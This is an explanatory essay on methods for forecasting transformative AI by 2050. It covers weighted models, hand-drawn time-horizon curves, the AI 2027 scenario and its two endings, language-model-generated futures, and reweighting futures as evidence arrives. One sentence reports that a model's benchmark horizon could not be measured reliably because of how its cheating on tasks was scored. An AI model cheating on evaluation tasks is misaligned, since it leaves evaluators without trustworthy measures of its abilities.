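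The next day, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that this six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

Waiting periods did better. Under this kind of rule, a company has to wait before using a new model to help develop the next one:

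| Length of wait | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to top-expert-dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions, and they assume that the company applies the rule throughout the period of rapid progress. The waiting period interrupts the feedback loop each time a better model appears, while the pretraining delay happens once.

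A forecaster could add "Anthropic delays pretraining" to a scenario tree, but would then have to guess how much the delay changed every later branch, and few people would have guessed the model's estimate of two to three days. The model can estimate this because, since August, it has explicitly simulated the leading company's training runs. However, it has no variable for the chance that Anthropic's example persuades other companies or governments to slow down, which could easily matter more than the delay itself.

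### Uncertainty about the model itself

Monte Carlo runs show how much a forecast varies with its inputs. Every run uses the same equations, so more runs make the result more precise but cannot reveal or correct an error in those equations.

To include doubts about the model, a forecaster can weight several different models. Suppose three of them give transformative AI by 2050 probabilities of 90%, 60% and 30%, and the forecaster trusts them with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The combined forecast is

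0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.69.

Evidence should change the weights as well as the inputs. The AI Futures Model had given November's speed-up less than a 4% chance. Suppose a forecaster had trusted it with a weight of 0.7 and an alternative with 0.3, and the alternative had given the speed-up a 20% chance. The model's new weight would be

(0.7 × 0.04) / (0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.20) = 0.32.

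Filtering the simulations updates the inputs but skips this step. Lifland and colleagues recognised the problem. They ran several simpler models alongside the filtered one and looked for reasons their model had been wrong, but reached no firm conclusion.

Correcting for unknown errors by hand is also difficult. In August, Lifland again pushed his dates later to allow for them. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, reduced the model's 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030 to 60%. Three months later, the evidence suggested that the model's forecast had been too slow. An allowance for unknown errors should usually widen the range in both directions, unless forecasters have good reason to expect the errors to go one way.

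Two models that share an assumption can agree even if that assumption is wrong. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) concluded that the AI Futures Model's results were fairly robust to simplification. In the simpler model, AI research output could be 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035 even without full automation. But both models assume that effective compute determines how much research AI can automate, and METR listed that relationship as one of the two main uncertainties. The comparison suggests that the larger model's extra detail doesn't matter much, but it doesn't test the shared assumption.

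Tadepalli (2026) challenges that shared structure in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. The AI Futures Model treats AI that matches top experts at everything as a further milestone of AI research. People who expect later dates often think that AI must first collect data in other fields, which faster AI research may not help with. A measurement of research speed at Anthropic is not evidence for either view, however many simulations match it.

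Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic may have given its researchers more computing power for experiments, and doubling that computing power relative to its trend could make overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. AI could account for nearly all of the speed-up only if it made researchers work about seven times faster. In that case, Tadepalli calculates, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. OpenAI researchers' answers to a similar question implied that AI made them only about 1.3 times faster.

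This objection is strong against the 2027 dates but much weaker against transformative AI by 2050, since even a ten-year delay would leave plenty of time. A bigger limitation for the 2050 forecast is that the AI Futures Model forecasts what AI can do but not how society responds. A forecaster can account for that response by attaching a small tree to the model's output. Suppose the weighted models give an 80% chance that AI will match top experts by 2045. If the forecaster thinks society has a 75% chance of being transformed by 2050 if that happens and a 20% chance if it doesn't, the overall probability is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.64, or 64%.

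## Sampling whole futures by judgement

A Monte Carlo simulation needs equations before it can produce a single future. Forecasters who don't trust any set of equations can produce the futures themselves. They imagine one complete future from today to the end of 2050, note whether transformative AI arrives in it, then go back to today and imagine another. The forecast is

number of futures that contain the outcome ÷ number of futures imagined,

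so 32 futures out of 50 would give 64%.

In path sampling by judgement, the forecaster imagines whole futures without using fixed nodes. One future might depend on a war over Taiwan and the next on a much cheaper training method, and the forecaster doesn't have to decide how the training method would have fared during the war. The amount of work depends only on how many futures the forecaster imagines, not on how many are possible. The forecaster can draw each future as a curve on a chart, write it as a history or generate it with a language model.

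### Fifty hand-drawn curves

The clearest example for AI is the blogger dynomight's 2025 forecast in *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*. People were then arguing over which growth curve the *AI 2027* timelines model should use, and dynomight wondered how much the mathematics contributed to the forecast.

In dynomight's view, mathematical models work best on subjects that follow well-understood rules with complicated results. The climate is a good example. The number of countries with nuclear weapons is a bad one, because a model of it would have to cover the politics of most of the world. A talented forecaster would probably do better by noticing that the number has risen by nine in 80 years and adjusting from there. The *AI 2027* model seemed closer to the second case, since it mostly extended one rising line and had no separate variables for money, computing power or better algorithms.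 (The AI Futures Model, which replaced it, does have such variables, so the criticism applies less to it.)

The alternative took four steps:

1. Plot the time horizons of AI systems from the previous six years, at an 80% success rate.
2. Draw a curve from the last point to 2050 that looks like a plausible future.
3. Repeat until there are 50 curves.
4. For each threshold, count the share of curves that have reached it by each year.

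The thresholds were horizons of one month, one year and ten years, because the *AI 2027* forecasters thought AI would need a horizon somewhere in that range to do AI research. The dates below are approximate.

| Time horizon | Share of curves that reach it by 2050 | Median date | 10th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 94% | April 2032 | September 2028 | April 2039 |
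| 1 year | 88% | October 2034 | July 2029 | May 2041 |
| 10 years | 54% | September 2037 | March 2029 | January 2045 |

Each row of dates must cover only the curves that reach its threshold, because the 10th percentile for a ten-year horizon comes before the one for a one-year horizon. That would be impossible if both rows covered all 50 curves, since a curve has to pass one year on its way to ten. Only 27 curves reach ten years. The middle of the full set is around the 25th curve to arrive, which is near the 93rd percentile of those 27, so the overall median for reaching ten years falls between 2045 and 2050 rather than in 2037.

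Changing the threshold moves the 2050 figure from 94% to 54%, and none of the three thresholds amounts to transformative AI. A forecaster would still have to judge how likely society is to be transformed by 2050 once AI can do software tasks of that length.

### The curves and METR's measurements

By late 2026 there was enough new data to check the curves, but time horizons are only comparable at the same success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines each horizon for a given success rate. METR's headline figures use 50%, while dynomight's curves use 80%, which gives much shorter horizons. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both for recent models. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had a horizon of 17.4 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80%. The 50% horizon is usually four to ten times as long as the 80% horizon, and *Two AI Metrics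 Diverged* (2026) uses a factor of five taken from METR's own work.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported METR's latest figures on 20 November. Public models reach up to 27 hours at a 50% success rate, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A fivefold gap would make that about 5.4 hours at 80%. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts 167 hours in a working month and 2,000 in a working year. If the doubling continues at the same rate, the wait for a one-month horizon is

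3.6 × log₂(167 / 5.4) = 18 months.

| Time horizon | Doublings needed | Date on a steady trend | Median of dynomight's curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5.0 | May 2028 | April 2032 |
| 1 year | 8.5 | June 2029 | October 2034 |
| 10 years | 11.9 | June 2030 | September 2037 |

A steady trend would reach the one-month mark before about nine in ten of the curves that ever reach it. A tenfold gap instead of a fivefold one adds only one doubling, or 3.6 months.

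The measurements are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about four months of progress at the current pace. The way cheating is scored can make a larger difference. According to Metavert, METR could not give a reliable horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, a gap of about 16 months of progress.

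Benchmark tasks may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside the two companies. He puts the best model's METR-style horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours with 80% success, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work (about 12 minutes). Naam reconstructed the 26.7 hours from a different index of AI ability. METR's November measurement suggests about 5.4 hours, which still leaves a 27-fold gap. This gap is a good reason to expect a long wait between a one-month horizon and a transformed society, though it doesn't make the curves wrong, since they are forecasts of the benchmark.

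The November figures are also weak evidence about the 54%, because that number depends mainly on how many curves flatten out before 2050, and a few fast years don't rule out a later stall.

### Is drawing just a worse way of stating a probability?

One reader questioned the purpose of drawing the curves, since the forecaster already has probabilities in mind, such as 10% for extreme acceleration, 20% for modest acceleration, 40% for the current trend, 20% for a modest slowdown and 10% for hitting a wall. The reader argued that turning these probabilities into curves and then counting the curves only reproduces the same numbers less accurately.

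Dynomight accepted the description but still found the curves useful, because it was easier to ask "what is one way this could go?" than "what is the probability of a one-year horizon by 2035?" The critic could not imagine drawing a future without settling the probabilities first, but Dynomight did not see how to do that, because there are far too many possible curve shapes to assign each one a probability.

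The critic's list does leave a lot undecided, such as when AI might hit a wall. A ten-year horizon by 2050 is plausible if that happens in 2045, but not if it happens in 2027. Someone who draws five curves that hit a wall has to decide when each one does. The curves also show other people what the forecaster assumed, and dynomight published them as a file that anyone could edit. But neither side cited evidence that drawing curves produces better forecasts than stating probabilities. It would be fairly easy to test this by asking both groups to forecast a trend that will have changed within a year.

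A second reader, who had tried dynomight's drawing tool, raised the more serious problem that people may spread their curves evenly over the possible outcomes. After drawing one curve with very fast progress, even someone who thinks such progress is likely feels a little silly drawing ten more on top of it.

Suppose a forecaster believes the following (the numbers are invented):

| Kind of future | Forecaster's belief | Share if curves are spread evenly | Chance of transformative AI by 2050 |
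|---|---|---|---|
| Progress accelerates | 40% | 33% | 95% |
| Progress stays on trend | 50% | 33% | 70% |
| Progress stalls | 10% | 33% | 10% |

The forecaster's beliefs imply 74%, but the evenly spread curves give 58%. Most of the difference is because the curves include more than three times as many stalls as those beliefs imply.

The tool was supposed to prevent this by showing only one curve at a time, so that each would be a fresh draw, but the reader had missed that instruction and kept looking at the earlier curves. Dynomight agreed that a set of curves might not match its author's beliefs, and gave the 2025 forecast as an example because it had allowed too little chance of acceleration.

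The same reader thought the forecast had been fine. They calculated that going from a three-hour horizon in April 2026 to one month by October 2028, close to the forecast's 10th percentile, would require the horizon to double every 3.75 months. They considered this almost twice as fast as the actual pace. But they used a calendar month of about 730 hours. With a month of 167 working hours, doubling every 5.2 months would be enough. METR's November estimate of the doubling time, 3.6 months, is faster than either.

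Forecasters who state probabilities directly can make the same mistake about acceleration. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says that in January she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than 40. By early March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, she thought this forecast was much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her January forecast, but METR measured it on new and harder tasks, so it is hard to tell whether the forecast or the March correction was more accurate.

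In a Hacker News thread, also titled *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, one commenter argued that the forecast dates depend entirely on where the time axis ends, because anyone could draw the same curves on a chart that runs to 2200. This overstates the effect, because the measured points are also on the chart and fix the slope that a curve has to start from. The axis still matters, because six years of data fill about a fifth of the width on an axis from 2019 to 2050 but only about 3% on one that runs to 2200, so they constrain the curve much less. Another commenter recommended repeating the exercise on several different plots of the same data. If the answers differ a lot, the forecast rests on an assumption that came from the chart.

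### How much error comes from having only 50 futures

Even forecasters who know their own beliefs perfectly will get slightly different answers each time they draw 50 curves. If the draws are independent, the formula for simulation runs applies here too. For the ten-year horizon, the typical error is

√(0.54 × 0.46 / 50) = 0.07,

or seven percentage points. Dynomight's 54% is therefore compatible with underlying beliefs anywhere from about 40% to 68%.

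Small samples are more likely to miss rare events. If an event has a 1% chance of occurring in any one future, the probability that it is missing from all 50 sampled futures is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%.

| Futures imagined | Typical error near 50% | Chance of missing a 1% event | Chance of missing a 5% event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 points | 90% | 60% |
| 50 | 7 points | 60% | 8% |
| 300 | 3 points | 5% | almost 0 |
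| 2,500 | 1 point | almost 0 | almost 0 |

At a minute per curve, 2,500 curves would take about 42 hours, which isn't much less than the 68 hours for a full tree of twelve yes-or-no questions. Fifty curves take less than an hour, and their error of seven points is acceptable for many purposes. Leaving out a 1% event changes the overall forecast by at most one point, but the omission matters much more if a reader preparing for disasters takes it to mean that the event can't happen.

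A person's imagined futures aren't independent, though. People remember the curves they have just drawn, so they may avoid repeating them, which spreads the curves too evenly, or they may keep to a similar shape. They also draw all the curves in the same mood, so someone who has just read about an impressive new model will probably show faster progress in all 50 curves than they would have a week earlier.

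If r is the correlation between the answers from two curves drawn in the same sitting, the typical error becomes

√(p(1 − p) / n × (1 + (n − 1) × r)).

A correlation of only 0.1 between the 50 curves raises the error in the 54% estimate from 7 points to 17. Drawing more curves hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would leave an error of 16 points. The forecaster would do much better to draw ten curves on each of five days spaced some weeks apart.

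A forecaster who spreads the curves evenly over the same range of possibilities every time will get nearly the same answer every time, so the method will look very precise even if the answer is wrong. A belief that affects every curve, such as that progress won't accelerate, distorts the result as much with 5,000 curves as with 50.

A large computer-generated sample can similarly miss some kinds of future. *The Customer Is the Builder* projects METR's horizons by fitting straight lines to their logarithms, and repeats the calculation 10,000 times with different random selections of the measured models. The sampling error is tiny, but every line is straight, so progress doesn't stall in any of the 10,000 futures. A forecaster interested in 2050 would learn more from dynomight's 50 curves, nearly half of which don't reach a ten-year horizon by then.

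### Writing the future one year at a time

A written history can cover much that a curve leaves out, such as elections, company decisions and laws. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like". He wrote a history of 2022, treated it as if it had happened, wrote a history of 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026. He aimed for the most plausible history he could write at that level of detail. Like the chain rule of probability, this method conditions each year on all the years before it, but it assigns no probabilities.

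Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls Kokotajlo's piece a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, was by then one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, so he was not a neutral judge. The piece is also hard to score because it contains dozens of predictions, many of them linked, and Kokotajlo attached no probabilities to them.

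OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after he published it, which limited what he could say in public. The sequel he had promised, covering 2027 and beyond, appeared as *AI 2027* in April 2025, after he had left the company. He wrote it with Alexander, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. Alexander joined to help with the writing, according to the notes in *AI 2027 Dwarkesh's Podcast with Daniel Kokotajlo*. The team again worked forwards one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and repeated the process.

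In the story, AI agents improve steadily through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they begin to do AI research, which speeds up the next generation of AI, and superintelligence arrives within months. The story has two endings. In the first, the leading company keeps racing and AI kills nearly everyone. In the second, which the team wrote afterwards to show a more hopeful outcome from the same starting point, the company slows down and people survive.

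People who check the story against events get very different results depending on what they measure. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues judged that AI was speeding up AI progress as much as it does in the story five months later. Naam, using figures from inside OpenAI and Google, calculated that the tasks AI can complete in the story are more than 100 times as long as those it can reliably complete at those companies. Both findings could be right, because AI could be very useful to researchers while still needing their help every few minutes.

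### A best guess is not a random draw

A writer who picks the most plausible continuation at every step produces a history with no surprises. In the 90/10 tree of twelve questions, this method always gives the twelve expected answers, but a path drawn according to the tree's probabilities would contain at least one surprise 72% of the time.

Writing a second best-guess history doesn't help, because a consistent writer would produce nearly the same one again. To get a random draw, the writer has to let chance decide what happens. If a development has a 10% chance, the writer could roll a ten-sided die and include the development only if the die lands on 1.

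The most likely date can also be misleading. Shortly before *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo had moved his own median for AGI to 2028, a year later than the story. Both dates can be sincere, because the most likely year can come before the median. Suppose someone gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, then 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and less in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of that year is only 25%, and the median is 2029. If a story is set in the most likely year, readers who take that year as the median will overestimate how soon its author expects AGI.

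One critic noticed that *AI 2027* tended to answer open questions the way OpenAI would have preferred, and thought this was unlikely to be chance. The critic was probably right about that. Bias towards OpenAI could explain the pattern, but so could a belief that current methods would keep improving quickly, which would settle many of the questions in the same direction. If the writers had instead drawn answers at random, weighted by how likely they thought each one was, the draw would sometimes have picked answers they thought less likely.

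### The charge of false certainty

Many readers complained that such a detailed story made the future look far more certain than it is. A Hacker News commenter objected that the story works only if everything goes perfectly, including the American government treating AI as an emergency and sparing no expense. This complaint is partly right, because a story with 30 independent details, each 90% likely, has about a 4% chance of getting them all right.

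People tend to judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, an error that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 they asked professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Other forecasters at the same conference estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of relations. The second group's typical estimate was more than three times as high, although every future that fits the second description also fits the first. The invasion gave a reason for the suspension, which made the longer story easier to believe.

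Kokotajlo has replied that a scenario like *AI 2027* is one path through a branching tree, and that the other branches exist even though nobody has written them down. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks he expected every detail to come true. It helps readers who see only the one path less, because people commit the conjunction fallacy even when they know that other outcomes are possible.

A reader in *Comments on AI 2027* defends very precise stories as a way to communicate which considerations their writers think are important and which events they find more plausible than the alternatives. A critic can dispute a particular event, much as critics of the ten-step chain could dispute the figure for Taiwan. It is much harder to dispute a bare claim that AGI is three years away.

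More of the tree is now in print:

- *AI 2027* itself has two branches, which separate when the leading company decides whether to slow down.
- *AI 2040* is where Lifland and colleagues send readers for the international agreement that they would like to follow an industry-wide pause.
- The five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations add ten more endings.

Published scenarios are useful for comparing routes to transformative AI, but counting them doesn't produce a forecast, because writers chose them for being interesting, hopeful or different from one another. If transformative AI arrives in ten of 13 published endings, that share is not an estimate of its probability.

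### Futures written by language models

With language models, the number of futures is no longer limited by the time people have to write them. A program can ask a model for 2,500 futures in separate conversations, but the model doesn't remember the earlier ones, so it can't deliberately make each new future different. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests having models generate whole scenario trees, so that people can see which actions lead to better outcomes.

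*SocialDreamer* (2026), a system that helps a person choose an action by imagining how others will react, shows two ways of turning such futures into numbers. In the first, a language model writes what happens after the action, then how the other people respond, then the situation that results. The system repeats this M times and takes the average,

(1 / M) × (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_M),

where v is the value of each future. To forecast an event, v would be 1 if the future contains it and 0 if it doesn't. In the second, the system keeps a limited set of different futures and weights each by its probability,

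p₁ × v₁ + p₂ × v₂ + …,

where each p is the product of the conditional probabilities along the path. The second method is a scenario tree with a language model choosing the branches, so it also needs an allowance for the futures that the model didn't think of.

A model can also write a story that contains the forecast. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) includes a prompt that asks for a short film script set just after the date of the event. In the script, the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss whether the event happened and what probability their models had given it. This yields one probability from one story, so it isn't a sample either. The model has to choose whether the event happened before it states the probability, which the prompt requires to be above 50% if the event happened and below 50% if it didn't.

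Futures written step by step are useful only if the model gets the steps roughly right. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in October in two settings where many people act at once: the board game Diplomacy and Polymarket, a betting market on real events. On Polymarket, the models forecast whether a price would fall, rise or stay the same over 24 hours, either directly or one hour at a time, feeding each prediction back in. The hourly method takes 24 steps, as many as a yearly history from 2027 to 2050 would need.

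| Model | Correct when forecasting step by step | Correct when forecasting directly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, with extra training on these tasks | 55.6% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, with extra training on these tasks | 57.0% | 59.0% |
| GPT-6-Luna, prompted only | 56.8% | 43.2% |
| GPT-6-Sol, prompted only | 54.0% | 53.4% |

The step-by-step forecasts had an unfair advantage, because at each hour the researchers gave the model the real trading activity up to that point. Direct forecasts were still better for the two models with extra training. Step-by-step forecasts were better for the two GPT-6 models, but we can't tell from this test whether that was because of the steps or the extra information. A forecaster writing a history of AI up to 2050 won't have such information, because the real events of 2035 aren't known yet.

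In the board game Diplomacy, errors build up when a model has to predict everyone else's moves. Ni and colleagues scored how well each predicted board matched the real one, with 100 for a perfect match. On the fifth turn, models scored about 86 if they had started each turn from the real board, but only 53 to 55 if they had started from their own predictions. Larger models did little better than small ones.

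The models' errors were also biased. On Polymarket, the models without extra training overestimated how often a price would stay the same, and the error grew over longer periods. In Diplomacy, most of the models overestimated how often a player's plans would succeed, because the opponents they simulated caused less trouble than the ones in the game. If language models have the same biases when they write about AI, they will produce too many futures in which little changes by 2050, and too many in which a treaty or a company's plan works as intended. Generating 2,500 futures would reduce the sampling error to one percentage point but would not correct either bias.

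Forecasters can look for these habits by having a model write futures for a period that has already passed, then comparing how often things change in those futures with how often they changed in reality. The period has to begin after the model's training data ends, or the model may reproduce events from that data instead of forecasting them. For a recent model, this limits the test to perhaps a year, much less than the time to 2050 that the method has to cover.

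## What is lost without fixed intermediate questions, and how to recover some of it

If a forecaster imagines 50 whole futures and transformative AI arrives by 2050 in 25 of them, the forecast is 50%. A scenario tree that gives the same overall probability would also contain dated questions and a conditional forecast for each answer, which people can use in ways they can't use the overall probability.

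### What a bare percentage leaves out

The most practical loss is a rule for changing the forecast. Suppose that by the end of 2028, AI can complete research projects that take skilled people a month. If the tree had a node for this milestone, the forecaster would have decided years earlier what the new forecast should be. Without one, they have only the 50% and must decide after the event, when excitement about the news or reluctance to admit a mistake can affect the answer.

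The source of a disagreement is also harder to find. If one person finds transformative AI in 25 futures out of 50 and another finds it in 10, they know they differ by 30 percentage points, but not whether they disagree about chips, regulation or the speed of adoption. An explicit model makes the source easier to find. After titotal criticised the *AI 2027* timelines model, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* calculated that the main correction would have delayed the model's median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. This showed how much that error mattered, although other disagreements remained.

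A third problem is that nobody can score a forecast of "no transformative AI by 2050" until 2051. Dated claims about nearer events can be tested sooner. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, the events the scenario places in the 33 months between its publication and the end of 2027 would take about 51 months, until mid-2029. By April, the *AI 2027 Tracker* listed 27 of the scenario's 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and only four as behind. The other 22 were still emerging or not yet testable. Such early grades can change quickly, and by November Lifland and colleagues thought AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario.

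A forecaster who gives only a single probability also loses the consistency check that a pair of conditional forecasts provides. They could forecast 50% for transformative AI while holding beliefs about the 2028 milestone that imply 67%, and not notice because they never wrote those beliefs down.

Finally, without fixed intermediate questions, the forecaster has no set place to estimate what a policy would change. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it wants to do this by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. A delay to 2040 would still leave ten years for society to change before the 2050 deadline, so the plan might succeed and barely affect the forecast. A tree that starts by splitting on whether the plan is adopted would give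 one probability with the plan and one without it.

### The case against fixed questions

These uses depend on good questions, and a bad set can be worse than none. A forecaster who used the 2009 Knoxville workshop's milestones as nodes would have been watching for AI that learned like a preschool child while language models learned to read from text. Even a good set may suit only the person who wrote it, which is why Hickman objects to imposing one tree on everyone.

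Whole futures can also contain events that nobody thought to list. For example, insurers might refuse to cover businesses that let AI make decisions, slowing adoption for ten years. A forecaster using a tree would lump that future into the catch-all branch, if they thought of it at all.

*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can identify the important questions in advance. It defines a crux as a question on which a model's forecasts disagree and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. Models forecast 59 college basketball games, nine times each, from scouting reports written beforehand. The researchers asked a model that had read all the reports to predict the cruxes. They then compared the finished forecasts in pairs to find the actual cruxes, and grouped the predicted and actual cruxes that meant the same thing.

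Only 13.4% of the groups contained questions from both lists. Randomly shuffling which list each question came from gave 39.2%, so the predicted cruxes matched the actual ones less often than they would by chance. For one game, a model predicted that free throws might decide the result, but the forecasts differed on points such as how many turnovers one team had forced in an earlier game. The overlap was also below chance for 15 Metaculus events, at 39.9% compared with 70.9% after shuffling. Asking for more specific questions did not increase it.

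This is good evidence that the questions a model lists in advance can miss what its forecasts depend on, but it is weaker evidence against trees. The study counted every crux equally, so missing a question about one old game mattered as much as missing one about an injured star. It also tested language models on events at most weeks or months away. Under this definition, a question on which every forecast agrees is not a crux, even if a surprising answer would overturn all of them. If there is peace over Taiwan in all 50 imagined futures, comparing them will never suggest a question about war, whereas someone building a tree might include one.

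Another test, *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), judges the questions a model names by how much a prediction market's forecast shifts when they resolve. The strongest model scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a baseline that picked the time of resolution at random. Both figures are small, and other news can move a market at the same moment, so the benchmark doesn't cleanly measure how informative each question was.

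### Tagging the futures afterwards

A forecaster can keep the freedom of whole futures and still get conditional forecasts by writing the futures first and choosing the questions later. They read through the 50 futures and tag each one according to whether it contains a particular event. Here are the counts for AI completing month-long research projects by the end of 2028:

| Milestone by end of 2028? | Futures | With transformative AI by 2050 | Forecast |
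|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 12 | 10 | 83% |
| No | 38 | 15 | 39% |
| All futures | 50 | 25 | 50% |

If the milestone happens, the forecaster sets aside the 38 futures without it, and the forecast rises from 50% to 10/12, or 83%. If it doesn't happen, the forecast falls to 39%. Without the tags, the forecaster couldn't use the same 50 futures to update the forecast in either case.

The update is imprecise because only 12 futures remain. Its typical error is

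√(0.83 × 0.17 / 12) = 0.11,

or 11 percentage points, compared with seven for the original forecast. A 95% range runs from about 55% to 95%, so the futures give good reason to raise the forecast but don't show by how much.

Tags can also correct an unrepresentative sample. The milestone occurs in 24% of these futures, but people tend to spread imagined futures too evenly, and on reflection the forecaster might give it a 40% chance. Keeping the two conditional forecasts and changing only their weights gives

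0.4 × 0.83 + 0.6 × 0.39 = 0.57.

They don't restore the check for contradictions, though, because all the counts come from the same 50 futures and so always agree with one another. To test their reasoning, the forecaster should write down a conditional forecast before counting. If they write 60% and the futures give 83%, either the futures are unrepresentative or the forecaster needs to reconsider the 60%.

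Some futures will be hard to tag because they leave out the relevant information. A hand-drawn curve of AI's time horizon contains nothing about regulation, and a story that never mentions a chip shortage doesn't rule one out. The forecaster needs a third tag for "not stated", and should settle those cases rather than count them as "no" by default.

To find useful tags, the forecaster can adapt Reber and colleagues' method and compare futures in pairs. In 25 × 25 = 625 pairs, one future contains transformative AI and the other doesn't, and the forecaster or a language model can look for the event that made the difference. They may not need to read every pair, since in the basketball study, comparing five of the nine forecasts turned up 61% of the distinct cruxes found by comparing all nine.

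A forecaster who tries enough tags can find a pattern in noise. A tag applied at random to 12 of the 50 futures has about a 1.8% chance of separating the outcomes at least as sharply as the milestone does. Someone who tries 20 unrelated, meaningless tags has about a 31% chance of finding at least one that does this. The forecaster should therefore choose tags using one set of futures and count them in another.

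### Reweighting as evidence arrives

News often makes a milestone more likely without settling the question. In that case, the forecaster can change the weight of each future instead of keeping or discarding it:

new weight = old weight × probability of the evidence in that future.

Suppose a report in 2027 finds AI completing some two-week research projects. The forecaster thinks this finding is four times as likely in futures that reach the 2028 milestone as in the others. The 12 futures with the milestone each get a weight of 4, and the other 38 keep a weight of 1, for a total of 86. Transformative AI arrives in 10 of the 12 and 15 of the 38, so the futures with it have a combined weight of 10 × 4 + 15 × 1 = 55, and the forecast rises to 55/86, or 64%.

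Uneven weights make the sample less informative. The number of equally weighted futures that would give the same precision is roughly the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here is

86² / (12 × 4² + 38 × 1²) = 32.

The sample of imagined futures shrinks quickly as events resolve. If two events each rule out 76% of the remaining futures, 50 futures shrink to about three. Starting with 870 would leave about 50, but few people will write that many. A forecaster who has few left can imagine new ones that start from the current situation. These will reflect what has happened, but also the forecaster's mood after the news. Deciding on updates in advance was supposed to limit the influence of that mood.

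### Scenario discovery

Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert described a more systematic way to find the important conditions in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2010). In scenario discovery, an analyst runs a simulation many times with different inputs and marks the runs that contain the outcome of interest. An algorithm then searches for a short list of conditions that includes as many of the marked runs, and as few of the others, as possible. Two measures describe how well it has done:

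- Density is the share of runs meeting the conditions that contain the outcome.
- Coverage is the share of all the runs with the outcome that meet the conditions.

Applied to the 50 futures, with invented numbers for the last two rows, the results might look like this:

| Condition | Futures that meet it | With transformative AI | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes month-long research projects by the end of 2028 | 12 | 10 | 83% | 40% |
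| No cap on training runs before 2040 | 34 | 22 | 65% | 88% |
| No cap before 2040, and a much cheaper training method by 2035 | 20 | 18 | 90% | 72% |

The 2028 milestone is a strong sign of transformative AI, but 15 of the 25 futures that reach transformative AI do so without it. The pair of conditions in the last row describes the routes better but is much less useful for early updates, because nobody will know until 2040 whether governments avoided a cap.

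*Scenario discovery* (2025), a university lecture, explains that analysts search for scenarios after running the model because people often see traditional scenarios as arbitrary or biased, and because it is difficult to choose a few in advance that summarise a wide range of uncertainty. A guide to the method, also called *Scenario discovery*, lists applications in climate policy and water management, where analysts already have simulation models, and says planners can use the method to find tipping points at which a plan needs to change.

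Fifty futures are too few for an automated search, which would find many accidental patterns. The method suits the AI Futures Model much better, because a computer can produce thousands of runs and set some aside to test the conditions it finds. But the search can only find conditions that the model contains. It would not discover that insurers could delay AI, no matter how many runs it covered, because the model has no variable for insurance.

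### A workshop on five-stage stories

People can also give conditional forecasts while writing scenarios. At a 2024 workshop co-organised by Eli Lifland, each participant wrote a story in five stages from the present to superintelligence. They then read, discussed and revised the stories in groups of three. To guide the discussion, readers considered what their median date for superintelligence would be if a story had come true up to a given stage. They answered similar questions about the chance that humanity would lose power to AI and the chance of a good future.

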